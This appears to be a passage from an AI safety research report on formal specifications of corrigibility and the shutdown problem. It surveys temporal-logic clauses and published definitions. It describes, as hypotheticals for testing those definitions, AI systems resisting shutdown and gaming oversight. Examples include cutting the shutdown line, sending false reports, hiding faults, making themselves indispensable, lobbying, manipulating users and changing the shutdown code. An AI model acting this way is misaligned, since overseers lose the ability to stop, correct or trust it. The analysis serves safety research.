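Exceptions create another loophole. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the duty to shut down to particular circumstances C, because the desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. The formula becomes G((press ∧ C) → F≤k off), where ∧ means "and". For a grid controller, C might be that the grid is stable enough to run without the AI. The AI could keep C false by keeping the grid close to its limits, and it would then be free to ignore the button.

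Verification engineers guard against vacuous truth by checking that the trigger can occur. P>0[F press], which requires some chance of a press, rules out the cut line but not an AI that leaves a one-in-a-million chance. A higher floor, such as P≥0.2[F press], rules out both the cut line and the false report. But an AI that works so well that the overseer rarely wants to stop it would also fail, and could pass only by giving her a reason to press.

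A clause without a trigger avoids the problem. P≥0.999[F≤T off] means that the system is off by time T with probability at least 0.999, whether or not anyone has pressed a shutdown button. Permission that expires follows this rule. However, the clause does not protect the overseer's power to stop the system before T. Gunter and colleagues' definition also concerns only whether the agent ends up in a safe state, and they acknowledge that an agent can satisfy it while temporarily resisting shutdown or improperly influencing the decision, as long as it shuts down later.

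### Forbidding particular acts

The specification can directly forbid the AI from cutting the line. If *line* marks the states in which the line works, G line means that it works at every step. But a storm that brings the line down would also violate this, so a rule about the AI's conduct is better written as G ¬cut, where ¬ means "not" and *cut* marks the AI's act of cutting the line. An outage caused by a storm then needs a separate rule. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, which can be written as another response with a deadline: G(¬line → F≤m (line ∨ reported)), where ∨ means "or".

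These rules are trace properties, which means a complete record of one run is enough to tell whether that run obeys them. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a trace property as a set of runs. A system satisfies the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

This definition explains why rewording the response formula would not have helped. If we look only at *press* and *off*, the system with the intact line can produce four runs, and the system with the cut line can produce one of those four. Any set that contains all four runs also contains that one. So the system with the cut line satisfies every trace property about *press* and *off* that the system with the intact line satisfies.

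G ¬cut avoids this because it uses a new label, but people have to think of every route in advance, including the button's power supply, the relay and the software that reads the signal. A rule against false reports would also be a trace property, provided the model records which reports are true, but an AI could follow that rule and still mislead people by choosing which true reports to give.

### What the overseer is able to do

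A specification can avoid listing routes by describing what the overseer must be able to achieve. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) treats the people and machines in a model as players in a game. ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F≤k off means that the overseer has a strategy that turns the system off within k steps, whatever the other players do. She needs this ability throughout the run, so the full clause is

⟨⟨⟩⟩G ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F≤k off

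The empty brackets contain no player, so the rest of the formula must be true however everyone acts. Without the outer G, she would only need to be able to stop the AI at the start, before she had any reason to.

In the three-step example, the overseer now chooses when to press, instead of pressing with probability 0.1. If the AI can cut the line, the clause is false, because nothing she does after the cut will stop the machine. The clause is false even for an AI that would never cut the line, because it covers everything the AI could do. To make it true, engineers have to remove the option, for example by running the line where the AI cannot reach it or by having the gatekeeper refuse the action. A weaker version holds the AI's actual policy fixed and considers only the states that policy can lead to.

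The false report does not violate the clause, because the overseer can still press the button. The AI has only made her less likely to want to.

A strategy for stopping the machine can also exist without the overseer knowing it. Suppose the button needs a four-digit code and the AI secretly changes the code. Typing the new code would still stop the machine, so the usual reading of ATL counts that as a strategy. But the overseer would have only a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing the code on her first try. The clause should therefore count only strategies that she could carry out using what she knows.

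*The Law of Stop* criticises existing oversight duties for leaving open who may order a halt, on what evidence and with what expertise. ATL's brackets force the specification's writers to decide at least who the overseer is. If any five of seven officials may order a shutdown, the clause has to hold for each of the 21 possible groups of five.

*The Law of Stop* also argues that the person at the stop point is a fragile safeguard, and that the safest design is sometimes a machine that first stops itself and then calls someone. In temporal logic, this is the response formula with *danger* in place of *press*. This design gives the AI less to gain from influencing the overseer, but the formula can be vacuously true in the same way if the AI can affect the sensors that detect danger.

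### Whether the AI changed the chance of a press

The false report leaves all four runs of the example possible and changes only their probabilities. Detecting this takes a comparison with what would have happened under another policy. Let π be the AI's policy and π₀ a stated baseline policy. The influence clause is

−δ ≤ Pπ[F≤3 press] − Pπ₀[F≤3 press] ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest change the specification allows, and each subscript names the AI's policy. Let δ be 0.05, and let the baseline be an AI that leaves the line alone and reports nothing, so that the chance of a press is 0.271. Cutting the line lowers this chance by 0.271, to 0, and the false report lowers it by 0.212, to 0.059. Both changes are larger than δ.

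No single run could have revealed this. Under the baseline, 72.9 per cent of runs have no press, so a run without one is no evidence of interference. The influence clause is a hyperproperty, which is a property that relates several runs of a system. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all runs the system can produce is one of its members.

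Many hyperproperties come from computer security. Ábrahám and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to work out a secret key by timing a program that uses it. The program is secure against this attack if each timing has the same probability for every key. A single timing isn't enough to establish that. The influence clause has the same structure, with the AI's policy in place of the key and the press in place of the timing.

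Ábrahám and colleagues extend a logic called HyperPCTL so that a formula can compare probabilities under different policies. A formula can refer to all policies or to some policy but cannot name a particular one, so engineers would have to build the baseline into the model, perhaps as a copy of the world in which the AI has only one action in each state. Kazemi and Paoletti's logic, PCFTL, fits better because it has an operator that subtracts the probability of an event under one named policy from its probability under another. Two formulas using this operator, one for each direction, express the influence clause.

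Choosing δ is hard because shutdown commands are rare. If the chance of a press in a given month is only 0.01, an AI that cuts the line lowers it to zero, a change of 0.01, which is well within a δ of 0.05. A proportional limit would be safer, such as requiring the chance of a press to be at least nine tenths of the baseline's. HyperPCTL can express such a limit because it allows multiplication as well as subtraction.

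The clause also doesn't restrict which runs the presses occur in. Suppose that under the baseline the overseer presses exactly when she sees a fault, which happens in 27.1 per cent of runs. If an AI hides every fault from her and stages a false alarm in about 37 per cent of the fault-free runs, the chance of a press is still 0.271. The AI therefore passes even with δ = 0, although the overseer now stops the machine only when nothing is wrong.

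One remedy is to apply the clause separately to runs with a fault and runs without one. Another is to limit the probability that the AI prevents a press that would otherwise have happened. The second is a counterfactual query about individual runs, the same form the 2024 ARIA thesis used for its limit on injuries.

The model may not contain enough information to answer such a query. Suppose it specifies only that the chance of a press is 0.271 under either policy. Switching policies could then never change whether the overseer presses, or it could change this in 54.2 per cent of runs, if no run has a press under both policies.

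Kazemi and Paoletti note that counterfactuals in Markov decision processes are not uniquely identified for this kind of reason. They adopt a convention under which an observed outcome stays the same unless switching policies makes some alternative relatively more likely. Under that convention, the switch changes nothing here. This is a reasonable default, but if the model left out the faults, a proof that relied on the convention would clear the AI that hides them all.

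*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) instead builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Roughly, "she would have pressed if the AI had not sent the report" is true if, among the runs in which the AI does not send it, she presses in those most similar to the actual run. This needs no probabilities, but someone has to define which runs count as similar.

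### Choosing the baseline

The influence clause depends heavily on the choice of π₀. An obvious candidate is an AI that does nothing. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA defines its limit on harm relative to this baseline. If the harm is "the overseer does not press", the same limit restricts how far the AI may lower the chance of a press. So the kind of specification ARIA plans to support could express this part of corrigibility, although the thesis does not propose this.

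However, doing nothing can itself change the chance of a press. If a controller that runs a power grid stops acting, it causes a blackout. Suppose the overseer then presses with probability 0.9 at each of three steps, for an overall chance of 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. A competent controller, with a chance of 0.271, differs from this baseline by 0.728 and fails the clause. To pass with δ = 0.05, a controller would have to alarm the overseer almost as much as a blackout does. A better baseline for a grid is the backup controller, which people already trust and which keeps the power on.

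The choice is partly a judgement about what people are entitled to expect. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same choice in their sketch of a definition of harm, which counts an outcome as harmful only if it is worse than a context-dependent default.

The clause can also forbid honest warnings. Suppose the AI discovers that one of its own sensors is faulty and tells the overseer, which raises her chance of pressing the button to 0.3 at each step. Her overall chance of pressing it over three steps becomes 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, which is 0.386 higher than under a baseline that reports nothing, so the clause forbids the warning. A specification meant to protect the overseer's decision would then withhold information she needs to make it.

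Researchers disagree about whether an AI should be allowed to cause its own shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the requirement of Soares and colleagues that an agent must not try to cause its own button to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops it, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Dropping it from the influence clause removes the upper limit and leaves only Pπ[F≤3 press] ≥ Pπ₀[F≤3 press] − δ. The honest warning then passes, while the cut line and the false report still fail. But an AI that preferred being off to doing its job could then stage repeated false alarms.

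A baseline that reports truthfully handles all these cases better. This baseline, π₀, takes the same physical actions as the AI but tells the overseer about any fault. When the sensor is faulty, the baseline's chance of a press is 0.657. An AI that gives the warning matches this, while one that keeps quiet lowers the chance by 0.386. When nothing is wrong, the baseline's chance is 0.271, so an AI that raises it to 0.657 with a false alarm breaks the limit. The limit can then apply to both raising and lowering the chance of a press without forbidding honesty. The hard part is defining a truthful report, including which facts it must contain and how prominently, since an AI can mislead someone by putting a warning on page 40 of a report.

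This baseline also misses influence that does not depend on reports. The grid controller made itself expensive to replace by postponing maintenance on the old gas plants. A baseline that takes the same physical actions would also postpone it, so the comparison shows no difference. The ability clause can catch some of this influence if it requires that the overseer can always stop the system at an acceptable cost: ⟨⟨⟩⟩G ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F≤k (off ∧ affordable). Someone still has to decide what is affordable, but the controller would violate the clause once the backup became too expensive, even if nobody had yet wanted to stop it.

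Published definitions of corrigibility combine these ingredients in different ways. None of the clauses is enough alone:

| Clause | Logic it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| After a press, the system is off within k steps | PCTL | An AI that makes sure no press happens |
| The system is off by time T | PCTL | Any attempt to stop it before T |
| The AI never cuts the line | Temporal logic over single runs (a trace property) | Routes that nobody listed, and reports that dissuade the overseer |
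| The overseer can always stop the system | ATL (a game property) | Whether she will want to, and whether she knows how |
| The AI changes the chance of a press by at most δ from the baseline | HyperPCTL or PCFTL (a hyperproperty or causal query) | Which presses occur, presses rarer than δ, and influence that the baseline shares |
| The AI rarely prevents a press that would otherwise have happened | A counterfactual query such as PCFTL can express | Cases that depend on causal assumptions the transition probabilities do not settle |

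## Existing definitions of corrigibility as candidate specifications

Some researchers define corrigibility by what an AI does and the effects of its actions, while others define it by what the AI prefers. A verifier can calculate the effects of actions from the world model, but it can check preferences only if it has a way to find out what they are.

### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control*, by Carey and Tom Everitt, gives the most developed behavioural definition. Its running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window when she does.

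The paper represents such cases with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others and which marks the AI's decisions and the human's utility. Every shutdown problem contains this path:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the AI's first decision, such as what to tell the user. H is her instruction, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the AI's decision whether to obey. S is the shutdown itself, and S = 0 means that the AI and all its subagents have stopped. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

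- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the AI and its subagents stop with certainty.
- **Vigilance:** the policy ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she can see, stopping the AI has a higher expected utility than letting it continue. She may also request it more often than that.
- **Caution:** E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does not leave the human worse off than the neutral level.

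The "do" in the first condition means that we set the instruction by hand, whatever the human would have chosen, so an AI can't meet the condition just because nobody presses the button. An AI that cuts the line between the overseer and the machine fails, because the machine would keep running if we set the overseer's command to "stop". *Human Control* also defines a weak version that requires obedience only to requests that actually occur, so an AI can satisfy it when nobody presses the button.

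Caution also rules out an AI making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never want to stop it, as the grid controller did by postponing maintenance on the backup plants.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. Suppose an overseer sees one of two equally likely readings from a grid controller. Letting the controller run is worth 5 to her after a normal reading and −8 after a bad one, while shutting it down is worth 1 in both cases. A vigilant overseer requests shutdown after the bad reading and the controller obeys, so she gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 on average. In general, vigilance and obedience ensure that she does at least as well as if she had shut the AI down at the start, and caution ensures that shutting it down at the start is worth at least 0.

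This is a modest guarantee, because vigilance depends on what the human overseer can see. Suppose the controller has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault. Running it is worth 10 without the fault and −50 with it, and shutting it down is worth 0. If the AI conceals any fault, the expected value of running the controller, given what the overseer knows, is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. She leaves it running, which counts as vigilant. If the AI reported any fault, she would shut down a faulty controller, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 10 = 9. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot withhold information to avoid shutdown, but this AI seems to meet their definition while doing so. It would violate the influence clause with a truthful baseline, since the concealment lowers the chance that she presses the shutdown button from 0.1 to 0.

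Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits some manipulation. For example, an AI might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the total effect is good, a vigilant human would have no need to stop it.

The greater difficulty for a verifier is that vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. Engineers who could write that function down could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for shutdown. Soares and colleagues wanted corrigibility because programmers may misstate their goals. *Human Control* therefore suggests approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. A specification could also replace caution with an explicit limit on the harm caused by switching to the backup controller. The proof would then show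 that the system stays within the limit, and people would have to judge whether the limit was low enough.

Obedience requires a definition of shutdown but no theory of what the human values. To check all three conditions, the verifier must examine the AI's whole policy together with a model of a particular human. If a less attentive overseer replaces that human, the same AI may no longer be shutdown instructable, and the proof must be redone.

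### Control compared with good results

*Human Control* calls a policy *shutdown aligned* if it always shuts down when stopping is better for the human than continuing, given what she can see. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse doesn't hold, because an AI can shut down at the right times without listening to anyone.

To see the difference, suppose half of a chatbot's users value more conversation at 1 and half at −1, and shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys users without manipulating them is worth 0.5 on average. Another chatbot manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down in the same cases, so it is also worth 0.5 and is shutdown aligned.

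The two differ in how they would treat a user who changed her mind. Alex Turner had proposed this idea under the name *non-obstruction*, and *Human Control* makes it precise. The definition uses a list of ways the human's values might change, each paired with the resulting change in her behaviour. A policy is non-obstructive if, for every item on the list, the human does at least as well as she would if the AI shut down. If users come to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot is worth −1 to them, which is worse than shutdown.

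Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the human vigilant. The benefit proof already shows that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction. For the converse, suppose there is any chance that the AI would ignore a request. We can then imagine a human for whom being ignored in that case is bad enough to outweigh everything else the AI does for her. The same argument applies if the AI might fail to ensure vigilance.

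This theorem is the best available reason to specify control rather than good results. It also explains why the conditions require certainty. A verifier that establishes obedience with probability 0.999 has not established non-obstruction, because some possible human would care enough about the remaining 0.001 chance of disobedience for the AI to obstruct them. But non-obstruction does not require caution, so an AI can satisfy it and still make itself indispensable.

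The paper's algorithm has the same form as a guaranteed-safe design. It maximises any given reward function R, with the three conditions as constraints. By construction, it returns a policy that satisfies the constraints if one exists, so the only difficulty is stating them.

### Interruptions during learning

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 definition of *safe interruptibility* concerns how an AI learns. Suppose a warehouse robot can work in a near aisle or a more productive far aisle, but a supervisor often stops it in the far aisle because people are walking there. The robot may learn that working in the far aisle yields little reward and avoid it even when nobody is there. A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, the robot learns in the long run what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

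Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It updates its estimates using the best action available next, so the supervisor forcing a different one does not matter. Sarsa, a similar method that uses the action actually taken, needs a small modification.

A verifier would have to examine the learning algorithm and the rule for interrupting it. The property would reassure a developer who wants to stop a robot during training without teaching it to avoid being stopped. But it does not prevent a trained system that can plan from working out that its supervisor is an obstacle to its goal. To rule that out, we need to know what the system is trying to achieve.

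### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues showed that a fixed payoff for shutdown makes an agent want either to prevent a press or to cause one. *Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed, replaces the fixed payoff with one that the agent recalculates for each action. Let U_N be the utility function for the ordinary task and U_S the one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If someone does, it receives U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action a:

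f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to get without a press, and the second cancels what it expects to get from shutting down. In the earlier example, normal behaviour led to a task worth 10, and misleading the programmers lowered this to 9. With the correction, whether or not someone presses the button, normal behaviour is worth 10 and misleading the programmers is worth 9. The agent therefore has no reason to mislead them, however much doing so would change the chance of a press.

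Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down after someone presses the button, and that it will not sacrifice any task performance to change the probability of a press. They also prove that before the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent certain that nobody will press it. This last result leads to two failures.

An agent with utility indifference does not prepare for shutdown. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would lower U_N by one unit. If the machinery keeps running after a press, U_S falls by a million units. The agent will still leave out the stop function, because the correction offsets the million-unit loss. Utility indifference therefore fails the requirement that an agent build only subagents that obey shutdown commands.

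The correction also gives the agent a reason to have its button pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same value after a press, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

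A later variant, *causal indifference*, avoids the first failure. The agent maximizes the sum of its expected reward when we set the instruction to "continue" and its expected reward when we set it to "stop". It has to do well in both cases, so it keeps its machinery stoppable, but it gains nothing by making either instruction more likely.

Even this does not protect the overseer. *Human Control* gives an example in which manipulating the human brings the agent a little extra reward, whatever instruction she then gives. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her, so she may fail to request shutdown when she wants it. Her expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down. The agents have no incentive to influence whether she presses the button, but their manipulation does so as a side effect. Proving that an AI is indifferent to shutdown therefore does not establish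 that it leaves people free to decide.

### Holtman's construction

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) takes up the problem that Soares and colleagues left open. His example is an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 to it until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps.

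In Holtman's simulation, an agent without his correction postpones the button press indefinitely if it can delay the press by two steps each time it lobbies. With the correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the button press and switches to electric cars, no matter how strong its lobbying power is.

The correction resembles the one in utility indifference, but the agent receives it once, at the moment of the press. Let V_N be the total reward the agent would earn from then on if it continued its ordinary task, and V_S the total it would earn by doing what the press demands. The correction is V_N − V_S. The proof then has three steps:

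1. After the press, the agent receives only the shutdown reward, so it acts exactly like an agent built for shutdown.
2. At the moment of the press, the correction is a fixed number that the agent's next action cannot change, so it still chooses the best action for shutdown. If V_N is 150 and V_S is 80, it receives 70 as a correction and 80 from shutting down, for a total of 150.
3. Before the press, any future in which the press comes is therefore worth the same as continuing the ordinary task. The agent acts exactly like one built only for that task.

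Holtman also puts the reward function inside the modeled world, where the agent or anyone else might change it. Soares and colleagues had treated the utility function as something outside the world that nothing could alter. Holtman's agent judges changes to its reward function by the current one, so it has a reason to protect that function, including the part that makes it shut down. Holtman adds a large penalty for reaching a state from which shutdown could not succeed, which gives the agent a reason to maintain the equipment needed for shutdown.

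The proof assumes that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and that neither the reward calculations nor the rest of the world's behavior depends on which reward function the agent has. The first assumption can easily fail. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars to delete the correction, and six are enough. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the visitor has to offer 5,006 cars. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible universe.

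He says that his agent meets all the desiderata of Soares and colleagues, but he proves only that it shuts down after the button is pressed and does its ordinary task until then. The agent must also neither prevent nor cause a press, and for this he relies on engineers to ensure that interfering with the button lowers the agent's production. If pressing or disabling the button loses the agent 1 per cent of one step's production, it leaves the button alone. If interfering has no effect on production, the agent is indifferent and may do either. If interfering gains it 1 per cent, it will do one or the other. Engineers can make a button hard to reach, but an agent could also influence whether people press it by putting a misleading sentence in a report, which would take almost nothing away from production.

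The treatment of subagents is also incomplete. The penalty stops the agent from building a second production line that cannot be stopped, but it does not stop the agent from building one that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars, not engines. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can redirect. This is plausible but unproved. In the second version of the paper, he adds that an agent that meets every desideratum may still lobby people for other reasons.

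### Thornley's three theorems

These constructions all adjust what an agent receives for shutting down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether any ordinary set of preferences would work. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent need not maximise expected utility, but its preferences must meet some weaker conditions. For example, its preference between two options must not depend on what else is available, and it must be able to predict its own later choices. He proves three theorems, which in rough form are:

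1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to prevent or cause a press later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The last theorem describes a trade-off between patience and shutdownability. Suppose a delivery robot can raise its chance of running tomorrow by 50 percentage points, and a day's running is worth 10 to it. To do this, it will sacrifice at most 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1 if it values tomorrow at a fifth of today, and at most 4.5 if it values tomorrow at nine tenths of today. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes would hardly resist shutdown, but nobody could use it to plan a week's deliveries.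 Dalrymple's shutdown timer involves a similar trade-off, because it rules out everything the AI could achieve after the deadline.

Thornley treats the theorems as a guide for designers. To be sure that an agent will not interfere with the shutdown button, designers must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. They therefore need to find a condition that an agent could violate and still be useful.

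### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley drops the assumption of completeness, which roughly means that whenever an agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one of them creates a preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown.

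Under this proposal, a delivery robot prefers delivering 21 parcels by evening to delivering 20 by evening. But it has no preference between either of these and delivering 5 by noon and then shutting down, and it would still have none if the evening total rose to a thousand.

Thornley defines these preferences by choices. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This raises the worry that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a capable agent is never certain when it will shut down. Whether it resists or allows shutdown, there is some chance of every possible length of time before shutdown, but the probability of each length differs between the two options.

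He then assumes that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as someone who likes all the prizes in a raffle equally will not pay to make one more likely. He derives *Neutrality* from this assumption, which means that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

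| Option | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip | 3 paperclips | 0.1 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips | 2 paperclips | 0.9 |

Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better if the agent shuts down early (1 against 0) and also if it shuts down late (3 against 2), so the neutral agent allows shutdown, even though its goal is worthless to people.

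Neutrality alone does not settle choices in which one option is better for short runs and another for long ones. Under a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, the agent adds up an option's utilities for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose spending now earns the user $1 however long the agent runs, and investing earns $0 if it shuts down early and $3 if it shuts down late. If each dollar counts equally, spending totals 1 + 1 = 2 and investing totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In Thornley's summary, the agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect the chance of shutdown at any moment. It can therefore be patient without giving up utility to delay shutdown, which is how the proposal avoids the trade-off in his earlier theorems.

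The guarantee against resistance holds only when the agent has another option that is at least as good as resisting for every length and better for some. Thornley thinks this is almost always so, because resistance takes time and energy, but he discusses exceptions. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It would block the button by accident, and he suggests having several ways to shut the agent down.

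The grid controller that postponed maintenance is a harder case of the same kind. Postponing maintenance saved money, which served the controller's ordinary task, so Neutrality does not rule it out. Adding buttons would not help, because the problem was the losses that stopping the controller would cause.

Another exception arises when the agent treats surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence of its power, and so expects to make 10 paperclips afterwards instead of 2. Neutrality+ then favours resistance, with a total of 0 + 10 = 10 against 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley answers that surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist with as little effort as possible and would probably fail. This is more reassuring about barricades than about persuasion, which can be effective with little effort.

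Critics of incomplete preferences also worry that a series of trades could leave an agent with them paying for something it could have had for free, so it might complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid them by making a plan and keeping to it. To train the agents, he proposes lowering their reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. He and his co-authors report that this works well with simple reinforcement-learning agents. It is not yet known whether it would produce the same behavior in a general-purpose system.

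### Shutdown as the goal

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, rather than one that is indifferent to shutdown. They argue that this goal is much easier to specify than human values. Such an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown, and if it became able to escape its controls, it would use that ability to shut itself down.

A shutdown requirement is easy to write as a formula. For example, P≥0.999[F≤T off] requires the system to be off by time T with probability at least 0.999. But the formula is useful only if *off* is defined well. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might keep part of the AI running for days. A specification has to define which of these counts as shutting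 down.

The clause also leaves open how the AI reaches shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that strongly prefers to have its shutdown button pressed, but cannot press it itself, may deliberately cause harm to persuade people to press it. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this danger and think that designers can overcome it. For a verifier, their proposal still needs a separate limit on harm, because a catastrophe that ends in shutdown also satisfies the clause. It also needs a way to make useful work a step towards shutdown, or the AI will simply stop.

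### What a gatekeeper could check

A gatekeeper that treats the AI as a black box can check only behavioural definitions of corrigibility. Suppose two AIs send their overseer the same accurate report. One does not care whether she presses the shutdown button, while the other would have lied if it had not calculated that she would find out. No test of their outputs can distinguish them.

Even obedience and vigilance cannot be verified by checking each output in isolation, because obedience covers what the AI would do after a request that may never come, and vigilance depends on what the AI will do later. The gatekeeper can enforce obedience itself by cutting off the AI whenever the overseer gives the command. *Human Control* allows for this, since in its model the human's instruction can shut the AI down directly. Alternatively, the AI's output can be a complete controller for a fixed period,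 as in Dalrymple's plan for ARIA. The verifier can then check the whole policy without examining the AI that designed it.

Definitions based on preferences require a system whose preferences can be read. Holtman's proof applies to a program that calculates the value of each action from an explicit reward function and picks the action with the highest value. To use the proof, a verifier would have to show that the AI is such a program and that its reward function contains the correction V_N − V_S. Engineers could build a planner this way, but Thornley notes that the most capable systems are produced by deep learning and that the people who train them have little idea how they work internally. Such a network may have no identifiable component that corresponds to the correction.

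Thornley's proposal lies between these cases, because he defines preferences by choices, which people can observe. A tester could offer the AI pairs of options and record what it picks. But the definition covers every pair the AI might face, and a finite number of trials cannot show that it always picks the same option from a pair. If an AI allows shutdown in all of 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it would resist less than about 0.3 per cent of the time in the same situation. The tester would also have to know the AI's beliefs, because the options depend on what it believes will follow from each action.

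A gatekeeper could use part of the idea without reading any preferences. Engineers would write a score for the task, and the gatekeeper would reject a plan if another available plan scored at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for some. For example, it would reject a plan that uses a delivery slot to disable the button. This would enforce a version of Neutrality on the AI's outputs, using the engineers' score and the probabilities in the world model. However, the gatekeeper would allow any interference that did not lower the score, and it would have to find the better alternative before rejecting a plan.

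### Corrigibility as a single concept

In a series of essays from 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms argues that corrigibility is one fairly simple concept and should not be assembled from separate requirements. He describes a corrigible agent, roughly, as one that tries to keep its overseers able to notice and fix its flaws. On this view, accepting shutdown, telling the truth and repairing a broken shutdown button all follow from that aim. He proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, but does not think any current formula captures it, including his own attempts.

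The definitions above give him some support. An AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it computing power is not corrigible, yet it can be shutdown instructable. Holtman's agent can meet every item on its list and still lobby. People recognise these failures without consulting the formulas, which suggests they are judging by a broader idea of corrigibility.

It is less clear that this idea is precise enough to be a single target. Soares and colleagues found a tension between preserving shutdown behaviour and otherwise doing the task as well as possible, and could not say how much time and effort an agent should devote to preserving that behaviour. They warned that an agent told to preserve it no matter what might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Two people who understand corrigibility might still disagree about when such an agent should stop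 checking and return to its task.

If Harms is right, developers might do better to train an AI towards the concept of corrigibility than towards any of these formulas. A verifier could still prove that the AI obeys a stop command, or that stopping it never causes more than a stated loss. But it could not prove that the AI fits the concept until someone defined corrigibility formally.

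## Representing the overseer and the shutdown command in the world model

If engineers attach the labels *press* and *off* to the wrong states of the model, a proof that the machine is off within k steps of a press is still valid, but it no longer shows that the overseer can stop the machine.

### Overseer, command and "off"

Suppose the specification for a grid controller defines the overseer as the engineer on duty. The controller also drafts the staff rota, because staffing depends on the expected load. It could give every night shift to an engineer who has never pressed the shutdown button. Whoever is on duty can still stop the controller, so a formula that only requires the overseer to have that ability stays true. To rule this out, the model has to include how people are assigned the role, and the specification has to limit the AI's influence on that process. A fixed list of names would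 solve the rota problem, but would leave nobody in charge when everyone on the list is away.

Engineers must also decide which physical event counts as the command. When the duty engineer stops the controller, she makes a decision, her hand pushes a button, the voltage on a wire rises, and a bit in the controller's memory changes from 0 to 1. The bit is the easiest event to model, but a short circuit can change it too. People care about her decision, which no sensor detects. Spoken commands are even harder to model, since an engineer who shouts "stop" may be talking to a colleague. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification can use a neural network to define a concept that is hard to write down. A network could learn to recognise shutdown commands, but the proof would then cover whatever the network classifies as a command, including its mistakes.

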